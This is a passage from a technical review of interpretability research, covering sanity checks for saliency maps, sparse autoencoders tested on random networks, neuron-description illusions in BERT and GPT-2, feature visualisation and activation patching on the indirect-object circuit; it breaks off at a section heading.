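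Multiplying the gradient by the input is a simpler explanation for the mixed results. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is also zero there and shows the shape of the digit whatever the weights are. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the signs included, the similarity fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers, even though the bird was still visible. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also attributes the failure of Integrated Gradients on images to the multiplication, and concludes that the method does not necessarily act as an edge detector.

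### Does the result depend on the task or the measure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images could have caused these failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight it. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then agree even if the method accurately shows what each network responds to. Photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception v3, often have a single centred object and could cause the same problem.

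In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks in which the same image could appear:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. If the method ignores the network, every difference is zero. A clear difference on even one task shows that the method depends on the network.

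They built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of an image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damaged ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided BackProp now passed the randomization test, because its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

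The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided BackProp is independent of the model. It is less useful to someone applying the method to an ordinary photograph of a bird. A random network would also have produced the outline they get, so the outline is no evidence of what this network learned, even if it happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad.

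Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measurement. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare two maps A and B is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For each patch of the image it is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. The test counts low similarity as success, so a program that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may explain part of their good result.

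Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers working as before. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and the lake should stay dark on the map. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 possible labels strongly correlated with the originals, so a large change in the map would have been wrong.

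For comparison, they blurred parts of each image in the map's order of importance and measured how the classifier's score changed. Guided BackProp clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, reversing the earlier ranking. But an edge detector might also do well, since blurring the outlines of the only object in a photograph would disrupt most classifiers.

The criticism about noise makes a pass in this test weak evidence for a method, because a map can change completely without being informative. The criticism about surviving layers excuses some failures under partial randomisation, but it does not cover the last step of the original test, in which every layer was random and Guided BackProp still drew the bird. A failure under complete randomisation shows that the method did not need the learned weights to produce that picture.

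### How a sparse autoencoder produces readable features

Saliency maps concern the input. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to describe what happens inside language models, and these have the same problem on a larger scale.

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons, using a direction in its activation space for each feature. These directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm because few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to recover those directions.

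It starts from an activation x. An encoder computes how strongly each entry in a large dictionary is active:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

where W_enc and b_enc are learned values and f sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec,

where d₁ is the direction of the first entry, z₁ its strength, and b_dec a learned constant. In the standard version, training minimises

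‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could write the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, for a penalty of 5λ. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the description with the lower penalty. Researchers hope that in a real model the description with the lowest penalty uses the same directions as the model itself, but neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty measures whether it does.

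A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, has 73,728 entries. That is too many for people to label by hand, so a language model does it. The model reads the passages in which an entry was most active and writes a short label, such as "terms related to measurements". A second copy of the model receives only the label and a mixture of new passages, and predicts which of them activate the entry. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5 when half the passages activate the entry. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million entries for the model GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods.

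A good score means that the label predicts when the dictionary entry is active. This is a stricter test than asking whether the label sounds right, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the concept and uses it, which is what researchers usually want to know.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with three random versions. For the first, they redrew all the weights at random while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. For the second, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the table that converts each token (a word or piece of a word)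 into numbers. The third was the model before its first training step.

They also needed a control in which labels should fail, so they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with new random values every time the token occurred. "Paris" then entered the network as one list of numbers in the first sentence and as an unrelated list in the second.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, labelled 100 entries. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted from the label whether the marks were in the right places. Heap and colleagues scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, and the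 gap narrowed as the models grew.

That pattern helps reconcile the result with an earlier one from Anthropic. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained network from a random one, but their network had only one layer. A study of chess-playing networks also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because an unusual concept appears in few sentences, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

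Heap and colleagues' explanation for the readable features starts with the structure of the text. Suppose the input x is already a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, and an autoencoder can find them again. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, but in small simulations, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes to increase it, even when the input was pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in language models.

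The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that their labels can be accurate even for a random network. Such a network handles the input "Paris" the same way each time, so a dictionary entry labelled "the word Paris" can accurately describe something in it. But a good label doesn't show that training put the feature there. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but blamed part of it on the labelling procedure. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

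Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. They used entropy, H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. An entry that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it tended to stay low, with entries responding mostly to one or a few tokens.

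But entropy alone would be a bad test, because the noise control's entries responded to nothing in particular and so had consistently high entropy. An entry is interesting when it covers many different words and its label still predicts them. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

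In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder. They had first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

They generated lists of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, each with its own random direction, and on average 20 features were active at a time. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each a dictionary of the right size and the right number of active entries. To measure the reconstruction they used explained variance,

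1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always answering with the average. To measure success, they looked for a dictionary entry close to each true direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

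With 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, many different dictionaries can rebuild the same data fairly well, a problem called non-identifiability. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in language, but a benchmark with correlated features gave the same ranking. TopK's success may not carry over to real models, where its partly random versions also did nearly as well as the fully trained one.

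For the real models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each of which kept one part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest as usual. In the first, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, which largely predetermined the passages in which each dictionary entry would be active.

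They then ran the usual evaluations. For interpretability, they used the label score. For probing, they trained a simple classifier on the single entry that best separated, say, positive from negative reviews. For editing, they took the entries active for "Paris", swapped in selected values from "Tokyo", and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

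The baselines came close to the fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores. The detailed results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries, are more uneven:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
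|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baseline with the best probing score did badly at editing, and the one that matched the trained autoencoder at editing was weaker at probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It explained more variance in all 30. Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is therefore too strong for the full set of results.

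Even so, the baselines keep much of the score. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, a dictionary of random directions kept almost nine-tenths of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate this score, because some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of entries will correlate with any given concept by chance.

The editing test is also weak, because an edit that does nothing would still score about 0.5. The score averages whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. In one configuration on Llama-3-8B, an autoencoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing test, yet its editing score was 0.485. The fully trained autoencoders reached only 0.53 on the same model. A small gap on this test is therefore weak evidence about random directions, since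 the trained autoencoders hardly edited anything either.

The baseline with limited movement is also not fully random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders could still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

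One possible defense of autoencoders is that a concept may be spread over a group of entries, so testing entries one at a time misses what training achieved. The results for five entries give this some support, since the advantage over random directions grew from about 3 points to 5. But Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers usually label and manipulate entries individually. Those labels are misleading if only the groups mean something.

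A score that barely differs between trained and random autoencoders is weak evidence about the trained one's features, so it does not show that they are false. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each measure.

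Later work suggests that small gaps in scores will be hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of evaluations for these tools. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. He also found that the others were less consistent across repeated runs on the same autoencoder, and worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones, than researchers had assumed. Because there is no list of correct features to check against, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* proposes testing whether autoencoders improve on existing methods in practical tasks, such as detecting a concept from very few examples. Success would show that the features are useful but, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's random heat maps, not that they are accurate.

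## Neurons in language models whose apparent meaning changed with the test text

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of texts or images, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ten or twenty. If those inputs have something in common, they name the neuron after it. Language models that label sparse autoencoder features work from similar lists. The method is quick, and it had seemed useful on image classifiers before people tried it on language models.

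In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) at first found clear meanings for many neurons in BERT, but many of those meanings disappeared when they switched to a different collection of text.

### Neuron 221

BERT's final layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as one neuron. They ran the same model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

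The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, someone pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron detected songs.

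To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for a property shared by at least three sentences in a set of ten. The property could concern content, such as flirtation, or form, such as length. The annotators knew the sentences' source, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Some of the top sentences were for neurons and others were for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers.

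| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four sources, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that retells the experiment, notes that it had no confidence intervals. With so few sets, there could be a real difference between neurons and random directions despite the similar figures of 80 and 82 per cent. But both figures are far above 14 per cent, so the annotators were not just imagining patterns in the sets of ten sentences. Something in BERT's activations ranks similar sentences highest, even for a direction that nobody has any reason to think BERT uses.

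### How one direction can look like two concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the text. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its activation. Within each region, sentences on the same subject lie close together.

An invented example, in which only two numbers represent each sentence, shows how these facts combine. Suppose one collection contains questions and the other contains encyclopedia entries, and the sentences on each subject cluster tightly around the position in the table. The neuron's value is the first number. The value along the random direction is −0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

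| Collection | Subject | Position | Neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (3, 5) | **3** | 2.2 |
| Questions | Dating | (0, 5) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Questions | Maths | (−1, 6) | −1 | **5.4** |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (3, −4) | **3** | −5.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Chemistry | (0, −5) | 0 | −4.0 |
| Encyclopedia | Animals | (−1, −3) | −1 | **−1.8** |

The neuron's top ten examples are all songs for someone who has only the questions, and all dated events for someone who has only the encyclopedia. Both lists are correct, but a value of 3 could mean either a song or a battle. The random direction looks just as meaningful, with maths at the top of one list and animals at the top of the other. Some cluster will lie furthest along any direction we choose and fill the top ten. A mixed collection would have put songs and battles side by side on the neuron's list, which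 would have made most readers suspicious.

The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most unusual 1 per cent of sentences, and even the most unusual 10 per cent. Such sentences could have caused the same effect, because a few of them ranked highly for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora questions made up 48 per cent of all the top-ten entries. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute some of the illusion to the annotators, one of whom reported 40 patterns in 25 sets while another reported 23 in 40.

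The experiment does not show that BERT's directions are meaningless. If a direction represents a concept, related words should become steadily more or less common as sentences' values along it rise. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups from the lowest value to the highest and counted each word in each group. A word's five counts can fall in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7 per cent of the time in a single source and almost never in all four. They found a steady trend for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within one source and for 1.9 per cent in all four.

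Some directions keep a meaning across different kinds of text, but far fewer than appear to when all the text comes from one source. The words with the most trends that held across sources were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which nobody would have noticed in a list of sentences about songs.

### Descriptions that GPT-4 wrote and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4. As with the labels for autoencoder entries, one copy of the model wrote a short description of the neuron from example passages, and another used that description to predict the neuron's activity. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

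OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and acknowledged that most scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, each accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI also warned that even these descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To test for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered it. The researchers checked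 the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

On average, a neuron was active on only 64 per cent of the examples that fit its description, and the description covered only half of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

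Huang and colleagues combined the precision (P, 64 per cent) and recall (R, 50 per cent) into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions clearly contained some information about their neurons. But within this group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (a correlation of −0.1).

A description of a neuron can score well and still be wrong because of how Bills and colleagues chose their test passages. They scored each description on ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the score can fall only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1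 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the test misses the error 99.5 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the problem is general. It gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to pets and a test set with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating pictures it covers | Share of pictures it covers that activate the neuron |
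|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at a neuron's top examples can't tell whether "animal" or "pet" describes it better. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They took a correct concept and added random inputs until it was twice as large, which should lower a useful score. On real neurons, the correlation score fell for more than 99 per cent when the test inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60 per cent when half were top examples and half were random, roughly the mixture that Bills and colleagues used. Only five of the 18 measures passed both this test and the reverse one, which removed half of the concept's inputs.

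Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron represents years, and GPT-2 correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If researchers replace the neuron's value with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is", the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on tasks such as changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words.

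This result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than the error rates are. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron could change the answer, which suggests that GPT-2 represents such concepts across hundreds of neurons. A description could therefore be right about when a neuron is active even if changing that neuron does nothing. OpenAI had also said that the method does not cover a neuron's effects. But the descriptions were mostly no better than random selection for choosing which neurons to edit.

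Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that description covers mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English for such explanations.

### Images made to activate a unit

Researchers who study image classifiers can avoid choosing a collection of images by making an image themselves, a technique called feature visualisation. They start from random noise and repeatedly change every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the unit's value. Each step replaces the image x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where a is the unit's value and η is a small number. After several hundred steps, the noise has often turned into something recognisable, such as feathers.

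Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that anyone able to alter a network can make its feature visualizations show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while barely changing its classifications. Because few people would expect such tampering, the researchers also tested Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, without altering it after training.

They used the units in the last layer, where the right answer is known because each unit scores one label. If an image made for the "cat" unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues made ten images for each of ten labels and compared activations layer by layer, using a correlation of ranks. They put the result on the scale

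(s_made − s_different) / (s_same − s_different),

where s_made is the similarity between the made images and photographs with the same label, s_same the similarity between photographs that share a label, and s_different the similarity between photographs with different labels. A score of 1 means that the made images resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble them no more than a picture of a pizza does.

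The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since those layers respond to simple things such as edges and textures. But the low scores continued into layers that earlier research had described as responding to parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed only because they are unlike anything in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains none of the objects the network had learned to label. Photographs of the same kind of object still resembled each other much more than the synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs therefore doesn't explain the failure, though the synthetic images may differ more from the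 training set than either dataset does.

They also proved that even a perfect method of this kind could not guarantee understanding, because it finds only the inputs where a unit's value is highest or lowest. For example, a unit might take a single number between 0 and 1 as input, with its lowest value at 0 and its highest at 1. Its value could stay at the minimum until 0.5 and then climb, or climb immediately and stay at the maximum from 0.5 on. The extremes are the same in both cases, but at 0.5 the value is the minimum in the first and the maximum in the second.

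This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often trained networks behave like that. In earlier experiments, people who saw such images could predict better than chance which of two photographs would activate a unit more, though seeing photographs that strongly activated the unit helped them more. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from testing one method on the last layer of one network. It is easier to accept their practical advice to use the images to form a hypothesis and something else to confirm it.

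### Choosing better examples

A list of a neuron's top examples shows which inputs in a collection activate it most, but not whether other inputs on the same subject would activate it, or whether inputs on different subjects would too. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend compiling such lists from several datasets, and recent studies of sparse autoencoders show how much this can matter.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested dictionary entries for Google's Gemma-3-27B that had labels such as "political leaders" and responded to a sentence in both English and Russian. He checked whether they also responded to English rewordings of the sentence and to the same sentence in Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. In a late layer, the entries failed to respond to 7 per cent of the English rewordings, 26 per cent of the Serbian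 sentences in the Latin alphabet and 35 per cent in Cyrillic. The gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne had selected entries that worked in English. This selection cannot explain the gap between the two alphabets, because the language, wording and meaning are identical in both. Someone using an entry labelled "violent content" to monitor a model would have no warning of such gaps.

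Even within one collection, the choice of examples can decide the result. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same entries repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency as

σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between entries and σ²_within the variance between repeated scores of the same entry. A value of 1 would mean that each entry always gets the same score. When they reworded the descriptions, scores of the type that Bills and colleagues used had a consistency of 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in another. When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same text, it fell to about zero in both. The average over all entries hardly moved in most conditions, so a researcher who reported only the average would not have noticed. These figures concern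 reliability, and even a perfectly consistent score could still be wrong.

Examples from the full range of activation help catch descriptions that are too narrow. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the descriptions is given up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the range. But wider sampling cannot help if the text lacks the relevant words. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an entry whose 45 stored examples in a public directory mostly showed the English word "the". When the researchers ran the model's whole vocabulary through it, the entry also responded to words for location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

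Counterexamples, which are inputs that fit a description but may not activate the neuron, can show that the description is too broad. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the results. The best counterexamples often closely resemble the inputs that activate the neuron most. *DECODE* (2026) reports an entry that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own entry. Each description looked accurate on its own, and the gap was noticeable only when someone compared the two entries.

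*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) combines several of these repairs in one test. For each entry, a language model must distinguish 20 activating passages, spread over four bands of activation, from ten passages with no activation and ten near misses. The researchers also score each entry with a description written for another entry, which shows how well a wrong description can do.

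## Interventions on GPT-2 that may work through a pathway the model does not use

Researchers cannot tell from a neuron's activity alone whether the network uses it, so they also intervene. In one of the best-studied cases, GPT-2 small is given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified in unusual detail which parts of the model produce this answer. Researchers later used these results to check a finer kind of intervention, and they still disagree about what the check showed.

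### The circuit that completes the sentence

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads copy information from earlier words to the current one, and the MLP then processes each word's position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers for each position that all later parts use as input. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the last word into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

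Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

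1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the final "to", four other heads use this record to steer attention away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining heads kept 87 per cent of the score difference. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, but their measure is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness because it compares only the results of the circuit and the model, not the processes that produce them.

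A stricter test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have the same effect on both if the circuit is complete. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference. Such gaps arise partly because GPT-2 has substitute heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, these heads took over the copying, so the score difference fell by only 5 per cent.

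"Interpretability in the Wild" used the circuit it describes to predict mistakes by GPT-2. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so a second mention of Mary should confuse it. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

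The study examined the MLPs much less closely. The model could still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer was disabled, but not when all of them were disabled together.

### Why intervene at all?

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2's neurons with a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input. Researchers can also patch a whole layer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting a layer's activation from the first sentence into the second changes the answer to "Paris", the activation carried information about the city, and later layers responded to it.

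Patching gives stronger evidence than a correlation, such as a probe's success, which may only reflect information already in the text. The researcher keeps the text the same and changes one internal value, so that change must have caused any difference in the output.

But researchers usually also want to conclude that the network relies on the same value when nobody intervenes. That conclusion seems fairly safe when they replace a layer's whole activation with one from a real sentence. It is less safe when they replace only part of an activation, because the result mixes two runs and may be an activation that no sentence would produce.

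They often have good reason to replace only a part. A feature may correspond to one direction among an activation's numbers, and replacing everything would also change whatever else the activation represents. To patch a single direction v, they compute

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v,

where a is the activation from the first input, b is the activation from the second, v has length 1, and v · a measures how far a extends along v. This gives b the first input's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

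A popular way to choose v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v so that patching it produces the desired answer as reliably as possible.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this kind of patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, even when the network does not normally use the direction. It can happen when a direction combines two components:

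- A *disconnected* component can take any value without affecting the output. It may still differ between inputs with and without the feature.
- A *dormant* component would affect the output if it changed enough, but it stays almost the same on ordinary inputs.

Patching either component alone has no effect. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is +1 or −1 and carries the feature, x₂ is always 0, and the output is x₂. Then x₁ is disconnected and x₂ is dormant. The output is always 0, so the network does not use the feature.

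Now we patch from a = (−1, 0) into b = (1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along the diagonal are v · a = −1/√2 and v · b = 1/√2, so the patch changes b's value by −√2. It does this by adding −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1) to b, which gives (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1). The output moves from 0 to −1.

Patching along the first axis alone gives (−1, 0), and patching along the second changes nothing, so the output stays at 0 in both cases. It also stays at 0 if we replace the whole activation. The diagonal patch changes the output because it uses the variation in x₁ to push x₂ to a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

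An MLP in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for interventions to work through a pathway the model does not use. It expands each position's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the space is disconnected from the MLP's output.

### The experiments on names and facts

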